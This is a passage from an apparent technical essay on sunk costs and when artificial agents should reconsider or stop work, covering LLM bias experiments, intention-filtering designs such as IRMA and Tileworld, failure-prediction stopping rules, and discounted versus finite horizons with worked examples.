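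Bose repeated the comparison under twelve conditions. The scenario was either a textbook one or an invented one that the model was less likely to have seen in training. The prompt either named the psychological effect under study or presented the decision as a routine task. The model had an agreeable persona, a disagreeable persona or none. In nine of the twelve conditions, the sentence about past investment made no difference to how often the model continued. In the other three, the difference was less than 2 percentage points, and in two of those the model continued slightly less often. Bose puts the effect in people at about 35 percentage points, based on earlier research.

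The same model reproduced some other famous results when the prompt named them. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people often repeated a group's obviously wrong answer. The model never did so when Bose presented the task as routine, but it did so 83.3% of the time in the textbook version when the prompt named the experiment. Naming the sunk cost effect produced no comparable change, possibly because textbooks usually present sunk costs as a mistake and explain the correct answer, so a model that has learned to recognise the question has also learned the correct answer.

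The scenarios may also have been too easy to reveal a small bias. They state that abandoning the project is more cost-effective, so a model that would otherwise stop would need a strong bias to continue. Most students did continue with the radar-proof plane in a similarly discouraging scenario, so the result is good evidence that this model lacks a bias as strong as theirs. It is weaker evidence against a small bias, which might appear only when the options are nearly equal.

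Bose also cites Pagliaro, who found weak or negligible sunk cost effects in eight models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested three models on questions that included some about sunk costs, but pooled the results with those for three other judgement biases. Warning the models about bias lowered their accuracy on the pooled set by 4.4 points, so such warnings may not be a reliable remedy.

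### Search agents that inherit a dead end

An agent at work is rarely told which option is better. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small collections of fictional documents and had agents search them to answer questions. For one question, the agent has to name the organisation founded by the curator of an event called the Norwick Trials. A trail of four documents leads through the curator, Dagny Hollman, to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. A second trail leads through the organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to a different company, which has no connection to the answer.

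Before an agent made its first search, Xiao and Yu gave it a record of ten searches that it had supposedly already made. In the dead-end version, these searches followed the wrong trail. The neutral version also had ten searches, of almost the same length, but they turned up only irrelevant documents. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own, and the invented searches did not count toward these. Xiao and Yu counted the agent as having switched trails if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

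| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
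| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

The drop was statistically significant for all nine models except MiniMax. (Claude Fable 5 did not take this test because its safety filter rejects invented tool records.) The documents on the wrong trail do not contain the answer, so an agent that fails to switch will not find it.

Yet both records contain ten searches, so the amount of past effort cannot explain the difference between them, though what the searches found can. A record of the wrong trail contains names to look up next, such as Ilsa Kalvane, and a keyword search for that name returns more of the same trail. The prompt then included the instruction to "continue your investigation from where you left off". After a dead-end record, an agent that followed this instruction literally would continue along the wrong trail even if it gave no weight to past effort.

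The agents still made a mistake. Ten searches without an answer are evidence that a line of search won't find one, and an agent that continues anyway is either ignoring that evidence or giving it too little weight. A designer who only wants to avoid wasted searches may not need to know which, because early-stopping methods can end the run in either case.

A comparison with agents that had no record does vary past effort. Without a record, all nine models switched every time. With a record of ten irrelevant searches, eight still switched every time, while Qwen3-Next's rate fell by 13 points, possibly because it had more text to read. Effort in general therefore seems to have little effect on most of these agents. But even a person who honours sunk costs might feel no attachment to a trail they had put no effort into.

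Xiao and Yu also ran a comparison much closer to Doody's test. They summarised the same ten steps in a short text and told some agents that this was their own work so far, and others that a previous assistant had done it. Both groups had the same information and were at the same stage. No model showed a detectable difference in switching, and for eight of the ten models in this comparison the data ruled out an average difference of more than 5 points either way. Qwen3-Next switched an estimated 8 points less after somebody else's work. This was not the expected direction, and the difference fell just short of significance.

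If these agents cared about their own past effort as Staw's students seemed to, the label saying who took the steps should have mattered. But the steps cost the user the same whoever took them, and an agent might be reluctant to waste anybody's effort, as people sometimes seem to be. When Arkes and Blumer described the radar-proof plane as the project of a company called Acme, 37 of 58 students still recommended finishing it, while 2 of 37 students in another group recommended starting it from nothing. A test that changes only who made the effort would miss this kind of bias.

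In a further, exploratory test, the agents did the unproductive work themselves. Xiao and Yu rigged the first five searches to favour the wrong trail, then let the search tool work normally. Opus 5 nearly always made a sixth search, and then switched 85% of the time. Qwen3-Next made a sixth search in only 25 of 200 trials, but switched in 24 of them. This rate is not comparable with its 23.5% after an invented record, because it covers only the trials in which Qwen3-Next chose to keep searching.

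### Varying only what the agent has spent

The studies of language models found different results partly because they gave the models different problems. o4-mini on its own and gpt-oss-120B usually chose the better option, but the descriptions they read made it fairly obvious. The search agents had to work out for themselves that they were searching in the wrong direction, while their records kept pointing to a next step in that direction. The model playing an executive with stock options could see which division was doing better but stood to gain from the other.

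A clean test would give copies of one agent the same decision and vary only how much had already been spent. The copies would need the same remaining costs, chances of success, reward, budget, personal stakes and instructions. They would also need the same record of what the work had revealed, so that the copies that had spent more did not also know more about the project. Because a high price can be a sign of a good project, the tester should explain that the past cost varied for unrelated reasons, as Arkes and Blumer did when they told theatregoers that the discounts were a promotion.

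The options should also be close enough in value for a small bias to show. In the three-payment project, an unbiased agent that has finished the first stage continues if the prize is above 28. If the tester varies the first stage's price, K, an agent with a quitting penalty of λK continues if the prize is above 28 − λK.

| Cost of the first stage | Lowest acceptable prize, λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
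|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 10 | 28 | 26 | 23 |
| 30 | 28 | 22 | 13 |

If the tester offers only a prize of 15, an agent with λ = 0.2 stops in every row, just like an unbiased one. A single scenario in which stopping is clearly better can therefore miss a moderate bias. The tester can try many prizes to find the one at which each copy switches from stopping to continuing, and see whether that prize falls as the past cost rises.

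In an experiment in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), players work towards a goal over a series of offers and may abandon it for another. The researchers calculated how much abandoning the goal was worth at each point, then estimated the value at which a player was equally likely to stay or leave. This method can show that a player persists too long, but not that past spending is the reason, because a player who merely disliked change would get the same score.

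With a search agent, the tester could make the tool fail at random, so that one copy of the agent needed 2 calls to reach a finding and another needed 20 to reach the same one. Both would then continue with the same notes and the same number of calls left. The tester would have to tell them that the tool now works, because otherwise the copy that had more failed calls would have good reason to expect more failures and stop sooner.

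## When an artificial agent should reopen a decision

In experiments like these, the tester asks the agent whether to continue or stop. In actual use, an agent usually has to decide for itself when to ask that question. The rule of ignoring sunk costs doesn't settle this, because it only covers how to compare the options once the agent is reconsidering. Comparing them also takes time and computing power, which are future costs that the agent should count too.

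Suppose the agent in the three-payment project has made one payment and hears a rumour that the prize has fallen from 50 to 25. If the rumour is true, stopping is better than continuing by 3. Checking the rumour and redoing the sums costs 1. If the rumour has a 1 in 5 chance of being true, checking gains 0.6 on average, so the agent should carry on without looking into it. If the chance is 1 in 2, checking gains 1.5 and is worth the cost. In general, it pays to reopen a decision when

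q × G > d

where q is the chance that deliberation will change the decision, G is the average gain when it does, and d is the cost of deliberating. But estimating q and G is itself a kind of deliberation, so an agent that did it thoroughly at every moment would save nothing. It needs a cheaper rule.

### Plans that filter options

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave intentions a central place in practical reasoning, alongside beliefs and desires. An intention is a commitment that settles a question. Someone who intends to cook pasta on Saturday no longer has to decide what to cook and can move on to where to buy the ingredients. The plan can leave details open, such as the weight of the cheese, but it has to be fairly stable, because someone who reconsidered it every minute would not save any thought.

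*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent, later known as IRMA. The agent finds new options by working out how to complete an existing plan or by noticing a change in the world. A compatibility filter then checks each option against the agent's plans. The agent deliberates about compatible options and ignores incompatible ones unless they meet one of the "filter override" conditions, which identify options important enough to consider anyway. An override only reopens the question, and the agent may still keep its plan.

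Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* distinguishes reconsidering an intention from revising it. Suppose you have booked a trip to New York to see a musical, and a favourite artist announces a concert near your home. Reconsidering means asking again which show to see. If you choose the concert, you must then revise the rest of the plan by cancelling the hotel and selling the tickets.

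Bratman and his co-authors illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that sets out to repair a computer display by replacing its picture tube. They call an agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it doesn't.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | Caution costs more than it gains |
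| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | Caution gains nothing |
| A different spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Keeps to the plan | Boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Keeps to the plan | Boldness misses a gain |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would delay important work | Keeps to the plan | Boldness pays |

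In the last case, the robot fits an inferior tube, though deliberation would have shown that another was better. Bratman and colleagues do not count this as a design fault, because the better tube would not have been worth the combined effort of deliberating and switching.

No override can avoid every mistake. If it admitted an option only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could adopt that option without deliberating. Making an override easier to trigger reduces missed opportunities but increases wasted deliberation. The 1988 paper suggests that an agent might adjust its own thresholds, raising them after too much fruitless deliberation and lowering them after too many missed opportunities. Knowing when to lower them is harder, because an agent doesn't normally find out what it missed by ignoring an option.

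### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulation called Tileworld in 1990 to test designs of this kind. An agent moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear as it works. Their override reopens the choice of hole when a new hole is worth more than the current one by a margin v. If v is 3, an agent heading for a 5-point hole ignores a 7-point hole but considers a 9-point one. With a negative v, the agent also considers some holes worth fewer points, which might be closer.

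*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (David Kinny and Michael Georgeff, 1991) used a simpler Tileworld and replaced the override with a timer. The cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, the bold agent waited until it had finished with its current hole, and others reconsidered at intervals in between. According to Cariani, bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, where they wasted no time on deliberation, and cautious agents did best in worlds that changed very fast.

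Pollack later ran a larger experiment, described in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, using a version of Tileworld where agents also had to refuel and could earn more by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. The experiment compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate, though the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds.

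Commitment helped most when the world changed at a moderate rate. In a slow world, few new options arrive and the agent has plenty of time to consider them. As the world speeds up, deliberation takes time the agent needs for acting, so filtering options saves more. In a very fast world, the agent completes only a few of the available tasks, so it loses more when it misses an opportunity.

Both experiments show that commitment can help, but Pollack found no rate of change at which the least committed agent won. The form of commitment may explain the difference. Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent could not respond to a new hole, however good it was, whereas a filter with an override allows exceptions. In the fastest of Pollack's worlds, both agents also scored so badly that there was little room for either to win. How fast the world changes relative to how fast the agent thinks probably matters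 in other tasks too.

### Cheap reasons to reconsider

Cariani wants a rule that works for any task and takes almost no resources to apply. He rejects comparing points because it is too closely tied to Tileworld. Suppose an agent wants to reach 100 points as soon as possible, has 97, and is walking towards a distant 8-point hole. It should notice a 3-point hole beside it, but an agent that follows a rule of comparing points will ignore it. He objects to timers because they respond to the passage of time, whereas the reasons to reconsider are changes in the world or in the agent's own attitudes.

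A more general rule, to reopen a decision whenever another option is sufficiently more desirable overall, would save the agent little computation. To find out how desirable an option is overall, the agent has to do most of the deliberation that the rule is meant to avoid.

Another approach, called metareasoning, treats deliberation as an action and estimates whether it is worth taking. In a Tileworld version by Schut and colleagues, the agent divides its average distance from the squares of the board by the estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated. It keeps its plan if the result is larger than the distance to its current hole. Cariani doubts that these quantities measure the value of deliberating, since they leave out how many points the new holes are worth and how near they are. He also thinks comparing two features of a board is hardly reasoning about reasoning. This second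 objection is mainly about the label, since a crude comparison can be useful even if it isn't metareasoning.

His own proposal uses what he calls the determinants of desirability, the separate factors that make an option attractive. The agent looks only at factors it already knows or can estimate almost for free. It reopens the decision if an incompatible option beats the current one on at least one of these factors by more than a threshold set for that factor:

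dᵢ(new) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ for at least one i

For example, suppose an agent is heading for a 5-point hole 12 steps away, with thresholds of 3 points and 6 steps.

| New hole | Gain in points | Steps saved | Reconsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points, 15 steps away | 4 | −3 | Yes |
| 4 points, 2 steps away | −1 | 10 | Yes |
| 7 points, 8 steps away | 2 | 4 | No |

The last hole is better on both counts, but neither improvement is large enough to trigger reconsideration under the rule. Cariani accepts that a filter that uses little computation will sometimes mispredict the outcome of deliberation. Adding points per step as a third factor would catch this case, but every such addition makes the filter more like full deliberation. The proposal also lacks a method for choosing the thresholds. Cariani calls for simulations that compare his rule with the alternatives.

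### Persisting to save thought

An agent with a filter continues by default because deliberating again would take more time and computation. This can look like honouring sunk costs, but an agent that does honour them responds differently when circumstances change.

| Change | Agent that persists to save thought | Agent that honours sunk costs |
|---|---|---|
| Past spending was higher, all else equal | Behaves the same | Is more reluctant to stop |
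| Deliberation becomes free | Reconsiders whenever something changes | Is still reluctant to stop |
| Somebody else reopens the question | Compares what each option will bring | Still counts past spending against stopping |

Progress on a project can remove the reason to reopen the decision to pursue it. After two payments on the three-payment project, only the last payment of 14 remains, so any prize above 14 justifies finishing. Checking the rumour that the prize has fallen to 25 can no longer change the agent's decision, so it isn't worth the cost.

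A designer could still let sunk costs influence the filter by making expensive plans harder to reopen. This is reasonable if the agent deliberated more carefully before adopting its expensive plans, because reconsidering them is then less likely to change the decision. In that case, the threshold for reopening a plan should depend on how carefully the agent deliberated, not on how much it has spent since.

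An agent that persists by default will sometimes keep a plan it would have dropped after more thought. Bratman judges the habit of reconsidering by its consequences over many cases, and a particular failure to reconsider by whether it came from a good habit. He limits this approach for reflective people, but conjectures that an unrestricted version may suit the design of artificial planners.

### When to stop a run

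A language-model agent often works on one task through many rounds of reasoning and tool use. Once it has opened the question of stopping, the condition is simple. In state s, it should stop when

V_stop(s) > V_continue(s)

V_continue is the value-to-go if the agent takes at least one more step and chooses well afterwards, including the chance to stop later. If a run must either succeed or fail, and the agent has to choose now between finishing and stopping, it should continue when

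pR − k > V_stop

where p is the chance of success, R is the value of success, and k is the expected cost of the remaining work. Suppose success is worth $2 and finishing will cost 30 cents. If stopping brings nothing, the agent should continue as long as p is above 15%. If the user could instead start again, with a 50% chance of success at a cost of 50 cents, stopping is worth 50 cents and p must exceed 40%. What the run has already cost appears nowhere.

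An agent can therefore be right to continue a run that will probably fail, or to stop one that would probably succeed. Most stopping rules for language models use a prediction of failure and leave R and V_stop to the designer. Such a rule can mistakenly stop a run that would have succeeded (a false abort) or continue one that will fail (a false continuation).

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can predict their own failure. Five models worked on box-pushing puzzles, multi-step searches, software repairs and warehouse management. The researchers recorded each run without a budget limit, then replayed it to the same model turn by turn. At each turn, the model had to give a range for how much more of the budget it would need or declare the task impossible within the budget. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the run had stopped the first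 time the model answered "impossible".

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | Turns in successful runs wrongly called impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

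Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and a common measure of its cost. Stopping early lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Token savings were largest in the warehouse and on software repairs, and close to zero on the searches, which usually ended before any warning came. These savings don't account for the tokens used to ask the model for a prediction at every turn.

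Whether this trade is good depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and half of them fail. A rule that saves half the cost of the failed runs but loses three successes saves about $25, plus whatever it would have cost to finish the three good runs. It pays only if a success is worth less than about $8 or $9. If a success is worth $100, the same rule loses $300 to save less than $30.

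False continuations were common. Even Gemini and GPT-5.2 let more than 40% of their failed runs continue to the end. On failed runs, after using 60% of the budget, the models still predicted more than 70% of the time that success was possible. The savings can still be large, because a single early warning is enough to end a run. All five models also underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. An agent that underestimates k will continue too often even if it gives no weight to past spending.

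### Stopping while keeping most successes

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predict failure from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, for each of the first six rounds of a run. A run ends early if a probe's failure score exceeds the threshold for that round. Given a random pair of one failing and one successful run, the first-round probe could identify the failing one 86% of the time in the best case. Predictions based on the agent's visible behaviour were barely better than chance that early.

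The user chooses what share of successful runs the whole series of checks should keep. Setting each check separately doesn't guarantee this share, because false aborts can add up. If two checks each keep 98% of successful runs, together they keep 98% if they stop the same ones, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Checking early can save more tokens, since a run stopped in round five has already used five rounds of them, but there may not yet be evidence of failure in round one. The method therefore calibrates the thresholds on one group of tasks, uses a second group to try 46,656 ways of dividing the permitted losses between rounds, and measures the result on a third.

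The researchers tested three small models on a crafting game and a simulated shop. The table gives the share of all generated tokens that the method saved.

| Task and model | Aiming to keep 90% of successes | 95% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 31.6% |
| Crafting, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| Crafting, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 6.9% |
| Shopping, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
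| Shopping, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% | 11.3% |
| Shopping, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 12.0% |

At the 90% setting, the series of checks saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much as the best single check. An agent that normally succeeds 50% of the time would succeed 45% of the time at that setting. These percentages are not comparable with BAGEN's, which count only the tokens in failed runs.

A formal guarantee that a stopping rule keeps a chosen share of successful runs requires a fresh sample of successful runs. If a rule keeps 98% of successes, the chance that it keeps all n successes in the sample is 0.98ⁿ. This chance must be no more than 5% to show with 95% confidence that the rule keeps at least 98%, so a designer needs at least 149 successful runs, even if the rule stops none of them. Showing that it keeps at least 99% takes 299. When the data can't support the chosen share, the method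 stops no runs. On a harder household task where Qwen3-1.7B rarely succeeded, the method saved only 1% to 4%.

The guarantee holds only while new tasks resemble the sample. False aborts are also hard to notice once a rule is in use, because nobody sees how a stopped run would have ended. A designer can track them by letting a random selection of flagged runs finish. This reduces the savings from stopping early, but it provides the labelled data Ruan and colleagues' method needs when conditions change.

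### Leaving a branch, or knowing enough

An agent can stop one line of work and continue the task on another. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an agent keeps several lines of search open and scores each after every step. The value of leaving a line is then the value of the best alternative. Because models tend to overrate their own position, the agent scores how much the latest step added instead of judging the whole line again. It chooses which line to continue at random, weighting each by its score raised to the power 1/r, where r is the share of the budget left. If two lines score 0.8 and 0.4, it picks the better one two thirds of the time at the start and about 94% of the time when a quarter of the budget remains.

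This formula lets past spending affect an agent's choices even when it does not affect the agent's prospects. Suppose two agents each have 5 tool calls left and the same two lines open, but one began with 10 calls and the other with 20. The first picks the better line 80% of the time and the second 94%. Neither is honouring a sunk cost, since the formula does not favour the line that has cost more. A formula based on the number of calls left would remove the difference.

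An agent may also stop because it already knows enough. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise this point in medical interviews and mathematics problems. Their objective multiplies the reward for the final answer by a discount factor γ for every step taken. Suppose γ is 0.95 and a diagnosis made now would be right 70% of the time. If asking one more question before answering would raise this to 72%, the discounted value of asking is 0.95 × 0.72 = 0.684, which is below 0.70, so the agent should answer now. If the question would raise it to 80%, the discounted value is 0.76 and the agent should ask.

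The interview training data came in pairs. The researchers found conversations in which one answer sharply improved the chance of a correct diagnosis, and labelled the point after that answer "terminate". They then replaced the last question and answer with a less useful exchange, so that this chance fell below 30%, and labelled the result "continue". Another language model wrote an explanation for each label. A model given ordinary training on examples had learned to stop more often as conversations grew longer, regardless of their content. Models trained on the pairs learned to stop when the decisive information arrived.

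CaRT's diagnoses were more accurate than those from a rule that stopped after the same average number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which were not in its training data, while the untrained model and the one with ordinary training did worse than the fixed rule. The written explanations had mixed effects. When the models classified the paired conversations directly, the version trained without explanations was right 84.9% of the time and the full version 66.3%. A new classifier trained on the models' internal representations was more accurate with the full version (77.4% versus 64.5%), but Liu and colleagues tested it on only about 30 conversations.

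## Finite, indefinite and discounted horizons

With a discount factor of 0.95, as in the diagnosis example, each further question reduces the value of a correct answer by 5%. A designer could instead allow ten questions without discounting, or let the agent ask until it is sure. These choices determine which future steps count and how much, so a project can be worth starting under one choice but not another.

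### Types of horizon and ways of adding up

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, distinguish three kinds of horizon. The agent's performance counts for a fixed number of steps with a finite horizon, and forever with an infinite one. With an indefinite horizon, the agent will stop after a finite number of steps, but the number isn't known in advance. Many tasks with a goal have indefinite horizons. For example, a program repairing a fault stops when the fault is gone.

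Suppose each repair attempt costs 1 and works 20% of the time, and a successful repair is worth 10. The agent needs five attempts on average, so persisting until it succeeds is worth 10 − 5 = 5. If each attempt works only 5% of the time, the agent needs 20 on average, and persisting is worth −10. The agent can simply add up its rewards and costs because it is certain to succeed eventually and nothing counts after that.

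Simple addition fails when rewards never stop. An agent that finishes the three-payment project returns to the side job and earns 4 a period forever, and an agent that never starts the project also earns 4 a period forever. Both totals are infinite, so the agent can't choose between the two options by comparing them.

Using a very long finite horizon can also go wrong. Hutter's (2006) *General Discounting versus Average Reward* shows this with a reward that grows while the agent waits. The agent can claim the reward only once, and gets (k − 1)/k if it claims in period k, so 0.5 in period 2 and 0.9 in period 10. An agent with a fixed lifespan should wait until its last period, so it waits longer if its lifespan is longer. An agent that applies the same rule to an endless life never claims the reward.

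The three usual criteria for a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are:

- **Total:** r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(T−1), for a horizon of T steps
- **Discounted:** r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1
- **Average:** the limit of (r₀ + … + r_(n−1))/n as n grows

If no single reward is larger than 1, the discounted sum can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so it stays finite even over an infinite horizon. Discounting also stops Hutter's procrastinating agent from putting off its reward forever. With γ at 0.95, the agent does best to claim the reward in period 5, when the reward is 0.8.

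Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment in which a different action is best under each criterion. The agent chooses once, at the start. The first action yields a reward of 2 on every step from the third onwards, the second yields 10 from the sixth, and the third yields 11 from the seventh.

| Criterion | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
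| Total over 5 steps | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 16.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Average per step | 2 | 10 | 11 |

A longer finite horizon changes the first row. The second action has the highest total over 6 to 15 steps, and the third has the highest over 17 or more. (Kaelbling and colleagues write that the second action is best over 1,000 steps, but these rewards give it 9,950 and the third action 10,934.)

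Under the average criterion, one-time gains and losses don't count. The three-payment project makes the agent 8 better off than the side job would over the same three periods, but spread over an endless future, that 8 adds nothing to the average. An agent that judges by the average alone is therefore indifferent between doing the project and skipping it, and would be even if the prize were zero. A refinement called bias optimality removes some of this indifference by using the extra reward from the early steps to break ties.

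### Working backwards from the end

For a finite horizon, the Bellman equation needs to keep track of how many steps remain. Let V_h(s) be the best achievable value-to-go from state s with h steps left. Then

V_h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_(h−1)(s′) ], with V₀(s) = 0

The agent first works out what to do with one step left, then uses the answer to decide what to do with two, and so on back to the present. A sophisticated Ulysses uses this method, called backward induction, when he works out before sailing what he will do on the island. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method needs no discount factor, because a finite number of bounded rewards has a finite total.

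Applied to the three-payment project, backward induction gives these values:

| Periods left | No payments made | One payment made | Two payments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (side job) | 4 (side job) | 40 (finish) |
| 2 | 8 (side job) | 30 (continue) | 44 (finish) |
| 3 | 20 (start) | 34 (continue) | 48 (finish) |

With one period left, an agent that has made two payments gets 50 − 10 = 40 by finishing. An agent that has made only one payment can't finish in time, so it takes the side job. With two periods left and one payment made, continuing costs 10 now and leads to the 40 in the row above, for a total of 30.

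An agent with two periods left should not start the project. It could make two payments before time ran out, for a total of −20, while the side job would bring 8. With three periods left, starting costs 10 and leads to the 30 in the row above, for a total of 20. The side job would bring 12, so the project is better by 8. The difference is still 8 over any longer horizon, since the agent does the side job afterwards in either case.

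The best action for an agent that has made no payments therefore depends on the time left. A policy for a finite horizon has to take both the state and the number of remaining steps as inputs. An agent may accept a project in March and refuse an identical one in November only because it is closer to the end of its evaluation period, though an observer may think its preferences have changed.

Uncertainty can produce the same effect. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot whose user has asked for coffee and has mail waiting. The robot earns 3 for each step on which no coffee request is outstanding and 1 for each step on which no mail is waiting. Fetching either item always succeeds, as does delivering mail, but delivering coffee succeeds only 30% of the time. With two actions left, the robot should fetch and deliver the mail, which earns 1, because the coffee would earn only 0.3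 × 3 = 0.9 on average. With three actions left, it should go for the coffee, because it has time for a second attempt if the first fails and would earn 2.43 on average, compared with 2 for the mail.

V₀ can also be an estimate of what lies beyond the horizon, as with a decision tree that has been cut short. If the agent with two periods left could sell the project for more than 28 after making two payments, it should start after all, because at a price of 28 the project yields −20 + 28 = 8, the same as the side job.

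An undiscounted total also lets the agent delay when there is time to spare. With four periods left, starting now brings 20 and then 4 from the side job, while starting next period brings 4 and then 20. Both total 24, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, which is a mild form of the problem with Hutter's reward.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Geometric discounting multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay, so a reward t steps away has a weight of γᵗ. The Bellman equation for an infinite horizon becomes

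V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

With an infinite horizon, the number of remaining steps is always infinite, so the best action depends only on the state.

In the project, the three periods have weights of 1, γ and γ². Starting is better than taking the side job throughout if

−10 − 10γ + 40γ² > 4 + 4γ + 4γ²

which holds when γ is above about 0.848. An agent with a γ of 0.9 gains 2.56 by starting. It would gain only 0.9 × 2.56 = 2.30 by starting one period later, so discounting also settles when to start.

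After one payment, the condition is −10 + 40γ > 4 + 4γ, which requires γ to be only above about 0.389. After two payments, finishing is best for any γ because the prize arrives in the same period as the last payment. An agent with γ = 0.6 would therefore refuse to start the project but would continue it if one payment had already been made.

Like the lowest prize that justifies continuing, the threshold falls because the agent has less left to pay. It also falls because the wait for the prize is shorter. This is not a sunk-cost effect, since an agent that inherited the project at this stage would have the same threshold.

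Discounting needn't mean that the agent cares less about the future for its own sake. Suppose the agent values all rewards equally, but after each step there is a chance of 1 − γ that everything ends and no further rewards or costs arrive. The chance of getting as far as a reward t steps away is γᵗ, so its expected value is γᵗrₜ. Adding these up gives

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

which is the discounted sum. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a robot that might break down at any time, and describe the discounted total as an ordinary total over a finite but uncertain horizon. On average, this horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps long.

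For the project, a γ of 0.9 corresponds to a 10% chance of everything ending after each period.

| What happens | Chance | Total from the project |
|---|---|---|
| Everything ends after the first payment | 10% | −10 |
| Everything ends after the second payment | 9% | −20 |
| The agent finishes | 81% | 20 |

The average is −1 − 1.8 + 16.2 = 13.4, the same as the discounted sum −10 − 9 + 32.4. The side job comes to 10.84 by either method.

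The equivalence concerns averages, so it holds for an agent whose utility is a sum of rewards but may fail for one that dislikes risk. Such an agent might accept a certain 13.4 but refuse a gamble with a 19% chance of a loss. The equivalence also requires the chance of stopping to be the same after every step and independent of what the agent does. If a robot is more likely to break down on the stairs than in the lift, a single γ for both routes leaves out a good reason to take the lift. The designer should then represent the breakdown as a state that the robot enters with a probability that depends on its action.

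Kaelbling and colleagues list two other ways to interpret γ. It can represent an interest rate, since an agent that receives money sooner can invest it for longer. If the rate is i per period, γ is 1/(1 + i), so the threshold of 0.848 corresponds to a rate of about 18%. Or γ can be a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. In that case its value reflects nothing about the task, and Boutilier and colleagues warn that discounting future rewards is hard to justify in many realistic AI applications. Whoever sets γ should therefore know which interpretation applies, because γ can be measured only if it represents a breakdown rate or an interest rate.

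### How far ahead a discounted agent looks

A discounted sum over an infinite horizon has no last step, but distant rewards eventually have too little weight to affect most choices. All the weights together add up to 1/(1 − γ). Those from step h onwards add up to γʰ/(1 − γ), so their share of the total is γʰ. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the ε-effective horizon as the smallest h at which this share is no more than ε. For geometric discounting, that is

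h = ln ε / ln γ, rounded up to a whole step

Hutter sets ε at one half, which gives an effective horizon of ln 2 / ln(1/γ) before rounding. Chen and colleagues use "effective horizon" for 1/(1 − γ), which Hutter calls the quasi-horizon. The two definitions give different numbers for the same agent.

| Definition | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the weight lies beyond: ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 13.5 | 69.0 |
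| Sum of all the weights: 1/(1 − γ) | 20 | 100 |
| At most 10% lies beyond (ε = 0.1) | 45 | 230 |
| At most 1% lies beyond (ε = 0.01) | 90 | 459 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, about 36% of the total discount weight lies beyond step 20. Hutter remarks that such an agent cannot or will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. This is a fair description only if rewards are of similar size throughout. A reward of 100 that is 60 steps away counts as much as an immediate reward of 4.6, which may well be enough to determine the agent's choice.

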